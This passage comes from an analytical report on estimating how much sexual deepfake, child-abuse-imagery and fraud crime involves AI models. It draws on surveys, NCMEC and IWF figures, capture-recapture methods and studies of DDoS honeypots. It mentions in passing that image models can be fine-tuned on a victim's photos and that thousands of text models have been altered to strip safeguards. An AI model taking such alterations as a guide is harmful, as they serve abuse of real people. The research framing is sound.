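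Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns* reports that one in eight personally knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. If the sample were random, the margin of error on the second figure would be just over one percentage point. The more serious problem is that people can report only the images they know about.

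The same survey gives some idea of how many people victim surveys miss, because a few respondents admitted making deepfakes. Education Week (2025) reports that 27 per cent of these creators had not shared the images. If those who had not shared images depicted as many people, on average, as those who had, a victim survey would miss at least 27 per cent of the people depicted, even if everyone whose image had circulated knew about it. The percentage comes from a small group, so it is only a rough guide.

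Thorn's newest survey, *2025 Youth Perspectives on Online Safety* (2026), covers 1,000 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half the teenagers reported at least one kind of sexual interaction online, but this figure combines deepfake nudes with sextortion and the sharing of real images. Preteens were less likely than in past years to tell anyone or get help in person after a sexual experience online, so hotlines and police could be hearing about a smaller share of cases in this age group.

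The headline results of these surveys do not identify the models that made the images. Thorn's 2025 key findings come closest, with creators describing easy access to the technology. A survey could ask creators which app they used, and some would remember. But a teenager who uploads a photograph to a "nudify" app sees only the result. The app may run an altered open-weight generator or something else, so researchers would have to find out what each app runs before they could use the answers to estimate the tool share.

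### How 67,000 reports became 1.5 million

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report it when they become aware of it on their services. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure, and most of those reports do not involve people using AI to make abuse images.

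| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Material other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI abuse imagery | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI, with no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
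| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | more than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | more than 133,000 |

(The rounded figures add up to about 1.43 million, a little short of the total.)

Amazon checked data it had collected to train its models against a database of known abuse images of real children. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of Amazon's resulting reports to NCMEC concerned AI-generated material (story carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). Amazon had set its matching threshold low enough to produce many false positives, so some of the reports may not have concerned abuse material. NCMEC could not act on the reports because they did not include the source of the files.

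Most of the increase of about 1.43 million reports from 2024 to 2025 came from companies scanning their training data. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. If those also came from training data, such scanning by Amazon and other companies accounts for about 1.08 million of the increase, or three-quarters. Removing all the training-data reports leaves about 390,000 for 2025, which is still nearly six times the 2024 total.

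The confusion lasted for months partly because the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, who studies online child safety at Stanford, explains that companies ticked it for new AI images, text prompts and old photographs in training data. News coverage in July 2025 cited the 485,000 reports from the first half of that year as evidence of a very large number of AI-made images, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. But at least 78 per cent of those reports involved no AI-generated material.

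Pfefferkorn concluded that the volume of reports of AI-generated abuse material was very low, but NCMEC's later breakdown makes that harder to support. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI abuse imagery. In 145,000 of these, however, someone used AI to engage with or alter an existing file, and NCMEC's categories do not show how many produced a new image. The reports are also not a count of offenders or victims, as EconoTimes notes in *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*.

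Companies also fail to tick the box when they should. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 among the files they received. The checkbox data therefore greatly overcounted reports about AI-made images while greatly undercounting the files themselves.

Changes in the law can also raise the number of reports. A 2024 act required companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as they already did with abuse images. In 2025 enticement reports rose by 158 per cent and trafficking reports by 323 per cent. NCMEC links both increases to the act and considers the new trafficking numbers a more realistic picture of trafficking that was already happening.

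The tool share is also hard to estimate because so few companies produce the reports. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports and OpenAI filed another 75,000, together 94 per cent of the total. MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material* cites a Wired estimate that OpenAI was reporting about 80 times as often as a year earlier. OpenAI can detect attempts on its closed models, but a person running an image generator at home will appear in the data only if the pictures later reach a service that scans for them, or if someone else reports them. Even then, the report may describe the picture without identifying the generator. Dividing these reports by type of model would therefore overstate the share of closed models, just as a count of published hacking cases does.

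### What counts as AI to a hotline or the FBI

Trained analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, examine each image, so its figures avoid the ambiguity of a tick-box. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* lists 4,586 AI-generated images for 2025, about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images the analysts recorded. AI-generated images and videos together totalled 8,029, up 14 per cent on 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The charity assessed 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That is about 2.75 times the average half-year rate in 2025.

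Analysts can count an image only if they recognise it as AI-made. The signs they use include obvious mistakes in the picture and the victim saying it is fake, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’: AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery, report finds* (2026). Both signs are becoming less useful. In 2025 the IWF's analysts found that they could no longer rely on the glossy look of earlier AI pictures, because many new ones were grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs. As more images pass for real, the count could level off while production keeps growing. One person can also generate many pictures of the same child, so the number of images is a poor measure of how many people make them.

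Reports from children are a separate source. Since 2025, under-18s in the UK who ask the Internet Watch Foundation's Report Remove service to take down sexual images of themselves have been able to mark the images as faked. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026). These reports come only from children who know about an image and want help with it. The option covers all kinds of editing, including methods that don't use AI, and some of the increase may reflect more children learning that the service exists.

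For fraud, the FBI published its first separate AI figures in its annual report for 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints that year, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), 22,364 of these complaints (about 2 per cent) carried an AI label, with losses of $893 million (about 4 per cent of the total). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, but only 7 per cent of the $8.6 billion that victims lost to such scams involved an AI label. The FBI acknowledged that its AI figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

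SecureWorld is probably right to call the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", but the numbers alone don't establish this, because victims can also blame AI for something a person did. Suppose that 100,000 of a million complaints involved AI, that 14 per cent of those victims mentioned it, and that 1 per cent of the other victims mentioned it mistakenly. Then 14,000 plus 9,000, or 23,000, complaints would mention AI. If AI was involved in only 20,000 cases but 66 per cent of those victims mentioned it, the same rate of mistakes would give 13,200 plus 9,800, which is again 23,000. The FBI's count fits both cases, though one has five times as much AI fraud as the other. To tell them apart, investigators would need to establish what the offender used in a sample of frauds.

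### Why victims can rarely name the model

Surveys of victims work best when the victims have lost money or have been shown a sexual deepfake of themselves. They can give a reasonable estimate of N for fraud against individuals, and a minimum for sexual deepfakes that circulate among teenagers. They are much weaker for images that the maker keeps private, and they miss break-ins that nobody has detected. Household surveys do not cover attacks on companies, but business surveys can count the attacks that businesses know about.

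Victims find it harder to recognise that AI was used than to notice the crime, and this gets harder as the output improves. A victim may realise that a voice is cloned if the person it imitates is in the same room. Even victims who recognise AI see only the output, and several models could have produced the same email or picture.

A single fraud can also involve several tools. An offender might write the messages with a closed model, translate them with an open-weight one and clone a voice with a third. The victim would hear only the voice and might not know that the other tools were used. A survey that recorded this as one AI fraud would be correct, but it would not show how much the open-weight model contributed, and an analyst would have to decide whether to count the case in the tool share.

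More interviews would narrow the margin of error on N without improving the estimate of w. Analysts can sometimes use the overlap between separate lists to infer how many cases are missing, but the overlap doesn't show which model was used if nobody recorded it. Offenders who agree to talk can name the model, and police can find the name on devices they seize from offenders.

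## Estimating unseen cases from overlapping records

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Criminologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with lists of people instead of catches.

### Two lists and their overlap

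Suppose the police have a list of 200 people who made sexual deepfakes, a hotline has a list of 150, and 30 people are on both. The police therefore know 30 of the hotline's 150 offenders, or 20 per cent. If those 150 are typical, the police know 20 per cent of all offenders, so their 200 names are a fifth of a total of 1,000. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the number of people on both:

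Total = (n₁ × n₂) / m

The two lists contain 320 different people, so the estimate implies another 680 on neither. When few people are on both lists, this formula tends to give too high a figure, and it gives none at all when m is zero. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the problem:

Total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives an estimate of 978. Even if nothing else is wrong, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 700 to 1,260, because the estimate depends on only 30 shared names.

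### What each failed assumption does

The formula requires a closed population, so nobody can start or stop offending between the two lists. Analysts must match the names correctly. The lists must be independent, so that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Everyone must have some chance of being listed, and on at least one list that chance must be the same for everyone. In the table, the lists always have 200 and 150 names, and only the overlap changes.

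| What goes wrong | People matched | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New offenders replace half the old ones before the hotline makes its list | 15 | 2,000 | 1,000 at any time, 1,500 in all |
| Analysts miss a third of the matches because offenders use several names | 20 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Analysts wrongly match ten pairs of different people | 40 | 750 | 1,000 |
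| The hotline passes names to the police | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Half the offenders are careless and much easier to catch | 48 | 625 | 1,000 |
| Another 4,000 offenders cannot get onto either list | 30 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

In the row on careless offenders, the police catch 35 per cent of the careless half and 5 per cent of the careful half, and the hotline records 27 and 3 per cent. Careless people therefore make up most of both lists, which increases the overlap and makes the population estimate too low.

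According to Cruyff, van Dijk and van der Heijden in *The Challenge of Counting Victims of Human Trafficking*, independence is arguably the hardest condition to meet with records of people. For instance, police refer trafficking victims to charities, so the same victims appear on both lists and the estimate is too low. If being on one list makes a person less likely to be on the other, the estimate is too high.

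Analysts can recheck doubtful matches and ask agencies whether they share names with each other. But the 4,000 uncatchable offenders in the last row affect neither the lists nor their overlap, so the margin of error is the same as if they did not exist.

### Adding a third list

With a third list, analysts can measure how strongly the first two depend on each other. Here are invented counts for lists A, B and C:

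| | On list C | Not on list C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 10 | 20 |
| On A but not B | 20 | 100 |
| On B but not A | 20 | 80 |
| On neither A nor B | 80 | unknown |

Among the people on C, the odds ratio between A and B is (10 × 80) / (20 × 20), or 2, so people on A have twice the odds of being on B as people not on A. If A and B were independent, the ratio would be 1. Suppose the ratio is also 2 among people who are not on C, and let n be the number of people on no list. Then (20 × n) / (100 × 80) = 2, so n is 800. Assuming independence instead would give an estimate of 400.

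Multiple systems estimation extends this to any number of lists. Analysts usually fit a model with one term for the size of each list and another for each pair of lists that share more or fewer people than chance would produce. With three lists, A, B and C, they no longer have to assume that A and B are independent, but they must assume that the dependence between A and B is equally strong among people on C and people not on C. They cannot test this assumption with only three lists, because fitting the model uses all seven known counts. The total still omits anyone who could never appear on any of the lists.

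### Repeat arrests on one list

A single list can also support an estimate if it records how often the police arrested each person. The simplest version assumes that arrests happen at random and that every offender has the same average number of them, λ, over the period. The number of people arrested twice, divided by the number arrested once, should then be about λ/2, and the number never arrested, divided by the number arrested once, should be 1/λ. Writing f₁ and f₂ for the numbers arrested once and twice gives a formula associated with the statistician Anne Chao:

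Never arrested = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If the police arrested 400 people once, 50 twice and 10 more than twice, the formula gives an estimate of 1,600 offenders who were never arrested and 2,060 offenders in total. Daniel Zelterman's estimator uses the same two counts to find λ, which is 2 × 50 / 400, or 0.25. An offender's chance of being arrested at least once is then 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 per cent. Dividing the 460 known offenders by this chance gives about 2,080 in total.

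Some offenders are much easier to catch than others, so Chao's formula gives a minimum estimate, as long as everyone has some chance of arrest. Zelterman's estimator calculates λ only from people arrested once or twice, so a few people who are arrested very often do not distort it much.

The criminologist Martin Bouchard used Zelterman's estimator to estimate the number of cannabis growers in Quebec. *Capture recapture to estimate criminal populations* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and Böhning, 2014) estimates the number of perpetrators of domestic violence from Dutch police records, with a model that lets the rate of police contact vary with people's characteristics. It concludes that the method is useful if analysts apply it with care.

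This estimate needs care partly because an arrest can change what an offender does next. Suppose that 25 of the 50 people arrested twice had given up, or gone to prison, after their first arrest. The police would then have 425 people arrested once and 25 arrested twice, and the estimate of those never arrested would rise from 1,600 to about 3,600. An AI company would have a similar problem with its list of banned users. Someone who returns under a false name looks like a new person instead of a repeat offender, which also inflates the estimate.

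### Victims of modern slavery in Britain

The best-known use of multiple systems estimation on a hidden crime is a British government estimate from 2014. The National Crime Agency had identified 2,744 potential victims of trafficking in 2013 from the records of more than 100 organisations. In *Modern slavery in the UK*, Bales, Hesketh and Silverman (2015) sorted these records into six lists, from local authorities, charities, police forces, the agency itself, other government bodies and the general public. Only 252 people were on more than one list.

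They started with a model in which the six lists were independent, then added dependence between pairs one at a time, beginning with the pair that most improved the fit and stopping when the next addition was not statistically significant. People known to local authorities were more likely to be known to charities and police as well, probably because of referrals. People reported by the public were less likely to be on most of the other lists. The final estimate was 10,000 to 13,000 victims, including the known ones, so the authorities knew of roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

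Bales and colleagues called these conclusions tentative, because the assumptions are hard to verify and some people may have been counted twice under different names. The figure still became the government's standard one, and researchers repeated the exercise abroad. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Estimating the dark figure of human trafficking and slavery victimisation in Australia* estimated that there were between 1,300 and 1,900 victims there in 2015–16 and 2016–17, or about four undetected victims for each detected one.

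### The argument over the British figure

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argued that the range of 10,000 to 13,000 was much too narrow. They examined a version of the model that combined the police and National Crime Agency lists, leaving five lists and ten possible pairs. Bales and colleagues had treated the lists in four of these pairs as independent because the dependence between them was not statistically significant. But when so few people are on both lists, a real dependence can easily fail to reach significance. For example, the model treated the local authorities' list and the public's as independent even though nobody was on both.

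When Whitehead and colleagues kept all ten pairs, the central estimate fell slightly, from 11,313 to 11,233, but the 95 per cent interval widened to 6,155 to 20,761. Even this interval assumes that the dependence between any two lists is the same for people who are on a third list as for people who are not. The British data are too sparse to test that assumption, and they found in simulations that the procedure was unsound when the assumption was false. They concluded that the method is not suitable for estimating the number of victims.

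Dutch figures support their concern. Cruyff and colleagues list five models of the same 2014 records, each allowing for more dependence than the last, with totals that rise from 10,542 to 32,646. They preferred the third model, which gave 17,812, because the more complicated ones fitted little better. A later analysis, which used six years of records and accounted for victims' age and sex and the type of exploitation, put the 2014 total at 7,840. Whitehead and colleagues point out that the intervals around the preferred estimate (14,026 to 23,874) and the later one (7,040 to 8,450) do not overlap, so at least one estimate must be badly wrong.

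The statisticians Olivier Binette and Rebecca Steorts later proposed testing such estimates on groups of known size. An analyst can treat the people on one list as the whole population and check how well the other lists predict their number. The British counts allow a rough version of this test. The police list had 1,102 people, of whom 65 were also on the charities' list, 75 on the government bodies' list and 5 on both. The two-list formula gives 65 × 75 / 5, or 975, which is close to 1,102, but with one fewer shared name it would have given 1,219. The test also cannot show whether the method accounts for victims who could not get onto any list, since everyone in it was on the police list.

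*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defends the method and argues that its critics misunderstood it. Silverman, who had produced the government's figure, re-examined it in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020). He reported that a few of the models he could have used give quite different totals, and that an analyst who chose a model by another method might pick one of them. More recently, the Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK* reviewed the available methods. Its reviewers wrote in Policing Insight that multiple systems estimation and careful surveys remain the best options, and that the 2014 estimate followed standard principles more closely than any other for the UK. They want a new estimate because many more offences now count as modern slavery.

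Even the lower end of Whitehead and colleagues' wider interval is more than twice the number of known victims. If the assumption about three-way dependence holds, the British lists are therefore fair evidence that the authorities missed most victims. They cannot show whether the total was nearer 7,000 or 20,000, and a government could not use such imprecise estimates to tell whether slavery had risen by 10%.

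### Decoy servers and the attacks they missed

Researchers can rarely check a capture-recapture estimate of crime because nobody knows the true number. In one area of cybercrime, they later obtained independent records, and the method's estimates matched them poorly.

Criminals can knock a website or a home internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. In a reflection attack, they send small requests to many poorly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send their much longer replies to the victim. Researchers study these attacks with honeypots, decoys that look like servers an attacker could use. When an attacker sends requests to a decoy, the decoy records the forged address, which identifies the victim.

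A Cambridge team ran a network of such decoys, typically 65 at a time, from July 2014. The network recorded 5.18 million attacks in about 1,000 days, as Thomas, Clayton and Beresford report in *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*. To estimate how many attacks they had missed, the team split the decoys into two groups and treated each group's records as a list. They kept sixteen decoys with neighbouring internet addresses in the same group, because these were likely to attract the same attackers and separating them could have inflated the overlap. They applied the two-list formula to each day and each type of server. The estimated average share of attacks that the network recorded ranged from 85.1 per cent for those using DNS servers (which look up internet addresses) to 96.6 per cent for those using NTP servers (which tell computers the time).

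The team also had leaked records from businesses that sell attacks. The decoys had recorded 91 per cent of the NTP attacks by one such business, Vdos, but only 2 per cent of its DNS attacks. For another, CMDBooter, they had recorded 14 per cent of NTP attacks and 1 per cent of DNS attacks. Thomas and colleagues described this as an "inherent shortcoming" of their analysis, because attackers who never use the decoys leave no data to extrapolate from. The DNS average also covered only the 727 days with enough data for an estimate. The team thought the other days probably lacked data because coverage was poor, so coverage on those days was probably among the worst.

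Later researchers compared decoy records with traffic records from internet exchanges, where networks pass data to one another. *The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (Nawrocki, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Cambridge decoys missed 96 per cent of the DNS attacks detected at one exchange in the summer of 2019. *DDoS Never Dies?* (Kopp, Dietzel and Hohlfeld, 2021) reports that a commercial decoy network recorded only 8.18 per cent of the attacks at another exchange.

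The most direct test used records from a company that sells protection against these attacks and has about a fifth of the market. In *SoK*, Nawrocki, Kristoff and colleagues (2023) searched the Cambridge data for the attacks on the company's customers from November 2021 to January 2022. The decoys had detected 11 per cent of the NTP attacks and 4 per cent of those using LDAP, a type of directory server. The researchers then counted even a single packet of data as an attack. This hardly raised the shares, because the decoys had received no packets relating to most of the victims.

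The two groups of decoys agreed so well because the same attackers were using both. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 attacks, only 1,000 come from people whose lists of usable servers include the decoys. Each group of decoys records 800 attacks, and 640 appear in both groups' records. The formula gives a total of 800 × 800 / 640, or 1,000 attacks. Together the decoys have recorded 960 different attacks, so their coverage appears to be 96 per cent when it is 9.6 per cent.

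Attackers had several reasons not to use the decoys. They could choose from millions of real DNS and NTP servers. The decoys stopped after a few replies so that they would not harm victims, which made them poor tools for an attack. Some attackers may also have recognised them as decoys.

Other research teams had relied on a related sign of completeness, called convergence. They reasoned that if each extra decoy reveals few new victims, the network must be detecting nearly all of them. In the Cambridge data, the ten most productive decoys found 87 per cent of the NTP victims that the whole network found. Nawrocki and colleagues concluded that convergence shows only that more decoys of the same kind would add little. Such decoys cannot reveal attackers who avoid all of them.

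The 11 per cent does not prove that the Cambridge team's estimate of 96.6 per cent was wrong at the time, because the two figures are several years apart and the Vdos records suggest that coverage of some attackers was high in 2015 and 2016. The protection company's customers are also not a random sample of victims. Still, three independent comparisons found coverage of 11 per cent or less, and the leaked records had already shown coverage of 2 per cent for one kind of attack. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024), a larger comparison of ten data sets, found that no two records of reflection attacks rose and fell together throughout a period of four and a half years, so an incomplete record can give the wrong trend as well as the wrong total.

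### Which records of AI misuse could be matched

Trafficking records are easier to compare than records of AI misuse. Van Dijk and van der Heijden, in *Multiple Systems Estimation for estimating the number of victims of human trafficking*, point out that a treaty gives trafficking a common definition and that European countries must have a system for identifying its victims. Officials in Britain and the Netherlands also gave each recorded person a unique identifier, which let researchers match the lists. Companies and agencies have no shared definition of AI misuse, as the confusion over the CyberTipline's "Generative AI" box showed, and no shared way to identify the people responsible.

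Some records could be matched today, but each kind of match would count something different. Hotlines and online platforms already compare abuse images by their digital fingerprints, so they could count the AI-made images that appear in more than one collection. They could use that overlap to estimate how many such images are in circulation, but not how many people make them. The estimate would be too low, because widely shared images are far more likely to reach two collections than images that a few people exchange privately.

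Banks and the police could match fraud reports by the payment involved. This would improve the estimate of all fraud, N, but most of the records would not show whether the offender had used AI.

Companies that run AI models could use email addresses, telephone numbers or payment cards to match the accounts they have banned. Each company could first scramble these details in the same way, so that none would have to reveal its customers. They could use the overlap to estimate how many people misuse AI services, including services that host open-weight models. Offenders with several identities would raise the estimate, and companies that warn one another about customers would lower it.

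Internet addresses are another option. In *Modern Slavery Research*, Silverman describes unfinished work with Rowland Seymour that applies multiple systems estimation to addresses in reports of online child sexual exploitation. The population is not closed, because addresses go in and out of use as offenders move or get blocked. The method therefore has to model this turnover as well as the overlap.

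None of the AI companies' lists would include someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home. Suppose that 1,000 offenders use AI services and another 4,000 use only private copies. If two companies' lists meet all the other assumptions, the formula will give about 1,000, and it would give the same answer if there were 40,000 private users or none. Lists from a third and a fourth company would only narrow the margin of error around 1,000, much as extra decoys made the Cambridge network's coverage look complete.

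A list that includes private users could solve the problem, but only if every offender has the same chance of being on it. Suppose the police know 200 of the 5,000 offenders, or 4 per cent, and this share is the same whichever tool the offenders use. The AI companies have banned 300 of the 1,000 service users, and the police know 4 per cent of these, or 12. The formula then gives 200 × 300 / 12 = 5,000, the correct total, even though the companies' list includes no private users.

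In practice the police are likely to catch a larger share of service users than of private users, because companies report some of the service users. Suppose instead that the police know 12 per cent of the service users and 2 per cent of the private users. They still have 200 names, but 36 are also on the companies' list, and the estimate falls to 1,667, a third of the true number. The two lists alone would not reveal the error. The decoy researchers found their own error by checking records from the victims' side, which covered attacks whether or not the attacker had used a decoy. Banks and firms that investigate break-ins have similar records, which cover crimes committed with any tool but seldom identify the model.

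If the police did catch both groups at the same rate, they could estimate the private users' share without the companies' list. Of the 200 offenders they caught, 160 would be private users, or 80 per cent, and the police could count these directly if investigators had established which model each offender used.

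## Traces of use, and identifying the tool in detected cases

People who take illegal drugs at home rarely tell officials, so researchers estimate drug use from the traces it leaves. This approach works less well for AI models, because running one privately leaves few traces.

### From sewage to a city's cocaine use

The body turns much of a dose of cocaine into a compound called benzoylecgonine, which ends up in the sewer. Researchers collect sewage over 24 hours as it enters a city's treatment plant, measure the concentration of benzoylecgonine and multiply it by the volume of sewage. Suppose this gives 100 grams for the day. About 29 per cent of the cocaine people take leaves the body as benzoylecgonine, and a cocaine molecule is about 5 per cent heavier than a benzoylecgonine molecule, so the city's residents took about 360 grams of pure cocaine (100 × 1.05 / 0.29). At a tenth of a gram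 per dose, that is about 3,600 doses. Researchers cannot tell from the sewage whether 3,600 people took one dose each or 900 people took four.

Wastewater testing can detect cocaine use because even secretive users' waste reaches the sewer, and because benzoylecgonine indicates cocaine and no other drug. Running a private copy of an AI model leaves no comparable trace. The computer draws electricity, but that doesn't distinguish it from a computer running a video game.

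Researchers also follow drug seizures and prices, which are harder to interpret. Customs officers seize more cocaine when smugglers ship more, but also when the officers search more lorries. A falling price can mean that more of the drug is arriving or that fewer people want it.

The multiplier method turns a known count into an estimate of the total. If B is the number of people in some record, and p is the share of the whole group who end up in that record, then:

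Total = B / p

Suppose 600 heroin users in a city entered treatment last year, and 20 per cent of the heroin users in a separate survey say they did. The estimate is 600 / 0.2, or 3,000 users. If the survey's margin of error puts the share between 15 and 25 per cent, the total could be between 2,400 and 4,000. A biased survey is a bigger danger. If the interviewers found their respondents outside a clinic, 40 per cent might say they had entered treatment, and the estimate would drop to 1,500.

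There is a count of detected AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but no estimate of what share of the total they represent. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. If its analysts see one in every 100 such images, offenders made 631,000, and if they see one in 10,000, offenders made about 63 million. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that the share is hard to estimate because offenders keep models and images on offline devices and exchange them over encrypted networks, where analysts cannot look.

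Police could estimate p by comparing the AI images on seized devices with the IWF's records. If 2 per cent of the images that arrested offenders had made themselves were already in those records, the total would be 6,310 / 0.02, or about 316,000. Police would have to leave out images the offenders had downloaded, since widely shared images are more likely to have reached the IWF. They would also have to assume that offenders who avoid arrest share their images as freely as those who get caught.

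### Downloads, altered copies and exposed servers

Open-weight models leave some public traces. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones: where people host a model, who downloads it, how they modify it, and what its shared output looks like. The paper warns that much of this information is self-reported and easy to falsify, and that it disappears when models move to file-sharing sites, private forums or messaging apps.

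Gpt-oss-120b has three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, but this figure doesn't show how many people use the model or how much they misuse it. The number of downloads that lead to a crime would be 300 a month at a rate of one in 10,000, or 30,000 at a rate of one in 100. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which helps to show who has the model but not what they do with it.

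Most people have lawful reasons to run a model themselves. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum on running models at home, where more than 61,000 people commented between March 2023 and January 2025. In the discussions they read closely, members wanted privacy, reliability and room to experiment, and some also wanted to avoid refusals they regarded as censorship. An interest in models without safeguards is therefore weak evidence of criminal intent.

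Altered copies give a little more evidence of purpose. Image generators are usually altered with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adjusts a base model. A user can train one on 20 to 30 pictures of a person in as little as 15 minutes, according to the IWF, and the base model will then produce that person's likeness. Mai and colleagues cite a count of 35,000 variants on public sites that could generate images of real people without their consent. For text models, Casper and colleagues put the number altered to disable safeguards only in the thousands.

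These counts include some models more than once, because people upload new versions and copies of each other's files. They also leave out models that a site has deleted but people can still get elsewhere. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) followed links posted on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and found 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. Nearly all were available from a single archive. For 63 per cent of the models on that archive, the original page on Hugging Face or the image-model site Civitai had disappeared at least once. A count of models on the original sites would have shown a fall in supply, even though the models were still available from the archive.

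The number of variants is also a poor guide to which models people use. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63,288 image add-ons on one large platform for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, and 69 per cent of those with a known base model were for Flux, a family of image generators. But Cui and colleagues attributed only 15 per cent of the fully synthetic sexual images they found on 4chan to Flux. The two shares need not match, because the platform's add-ons serve many purposes, including landscapes and cartoons.

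Some people who run a model at home accidentally leave it open to the internet, where security companies can find it by scanning. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported that 293 days of scanning had found about 175,000 exposed computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for operating open-weight models. About 23,000 of those computers accounted for most of the sightings. Such a count can include the same home computer several times if its internet address changes, and it misses computers that are properly configured. An offender who chose a private model to avoid detection has a strong reason to configure it properly. Strangers can also send requests to an exposed computer, so its owner may not know about any misuse.

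Hosting companies see more of what customers do. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models handled about a third of its traffic, measured in tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process. The figure excludes private use and customers who go straight to a host. It also counts some text many times, because a model working through a long task often receives the whole conversation again at every step. Open-weight models' share of misuse could also differ widely from their share of traffic, and could be a tenth or nearly all of it.

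### Where the figure of 500 models comes from

In October 2026, Tangermann reported in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (2026) that offenders were using more than 500 open-source models to make child sexual abuse material, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. The source is Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety researcher at Thorn, who was speaking to Bloomberg. The article does not list the models or explain how they were counted. It also repeats NCMEC's 1.5 million reports as a count of AI-generated material, although most concerned training data.

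Portnoff is well placed to know, because Thorn works with AI companies and model-sharing sites on this problem. Thorn's *2025 impact report* states that companies in one of its programmes had removed from their platforms hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery. This is consistent with a figure in the hundreds, but the two numbers may not count the same thing.

How to interpret the figure of 500 depends on what counts as a model. The IWF found 202 models on one dark web forum in December 2025, including some trained to imitate particular victims or child actors. If add-ons like these count, 500 is probably far too low for the whole internet, but it is surprisingly high if only base models count, since a few families dominate image generation. Part of the more than fortyfold rise could also come from investigators searching harder, or from counting add-ons now but not two years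 ago. Even a perfect list of models would not help much with estimating N, because an offender can train many add-ons or share one with many others.

### What police learned from tracing guns

Estimating the tool share, w, requires identifying the tool used in individual cases, as American police have long done with guns. When officers recover a gun, they can ask the ATF, the federal firearms agency, to trace it. The agency uses the serial number to follow the gun from the manufacturer through the wholesaler to a shop and its first buyer. The trace usually ends there because later private sales often leave no record.

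The ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns that criminals use. Police recover only some crime guns, trace only some of those, and also trace some guns that were not used in a violent crime. If police recover 500 pistols and 500 other guns, and trace 80 per cent of the pistols but only 40 per cent of the rest, pistols will make up two-thirds of the traces but only half of the recovered guns. Some cities have removed this bias by tracing every gun they recover, but their data still leave out guns that are never recovered, such as those thrown into a river.

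Police could count home-made guns even though the ATF could rarely trace them. People assemble these guns from kits or print the parts, and the guns have no serial number. Between 2016 and 2021 the ATF found an individual buyer for only about 1 per cent of the suspected home-made guns that police sent it. Police sent it 1,629 in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023.

An officer can tell that a gun is home-made without knowing who made it. Similarly, an analyst estimating w only has to establish that an offender's model was open-weight, not who downloaded it or when. The growth in the gun figures is harder to interpret, because part of it came from better recording. Many departments had seen no point in sending in guns without serial numbers, and officers had to learn to recognise them. If police forces start noting which AI models they find on suspects' computers, their figures will probably rise for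 the first few years for the same reason.

### Files on a suspect's computer

The best place to look for the model is the offender's own computer, because a model seldom leaves anything with the victim as definite as a gun found at the scene.

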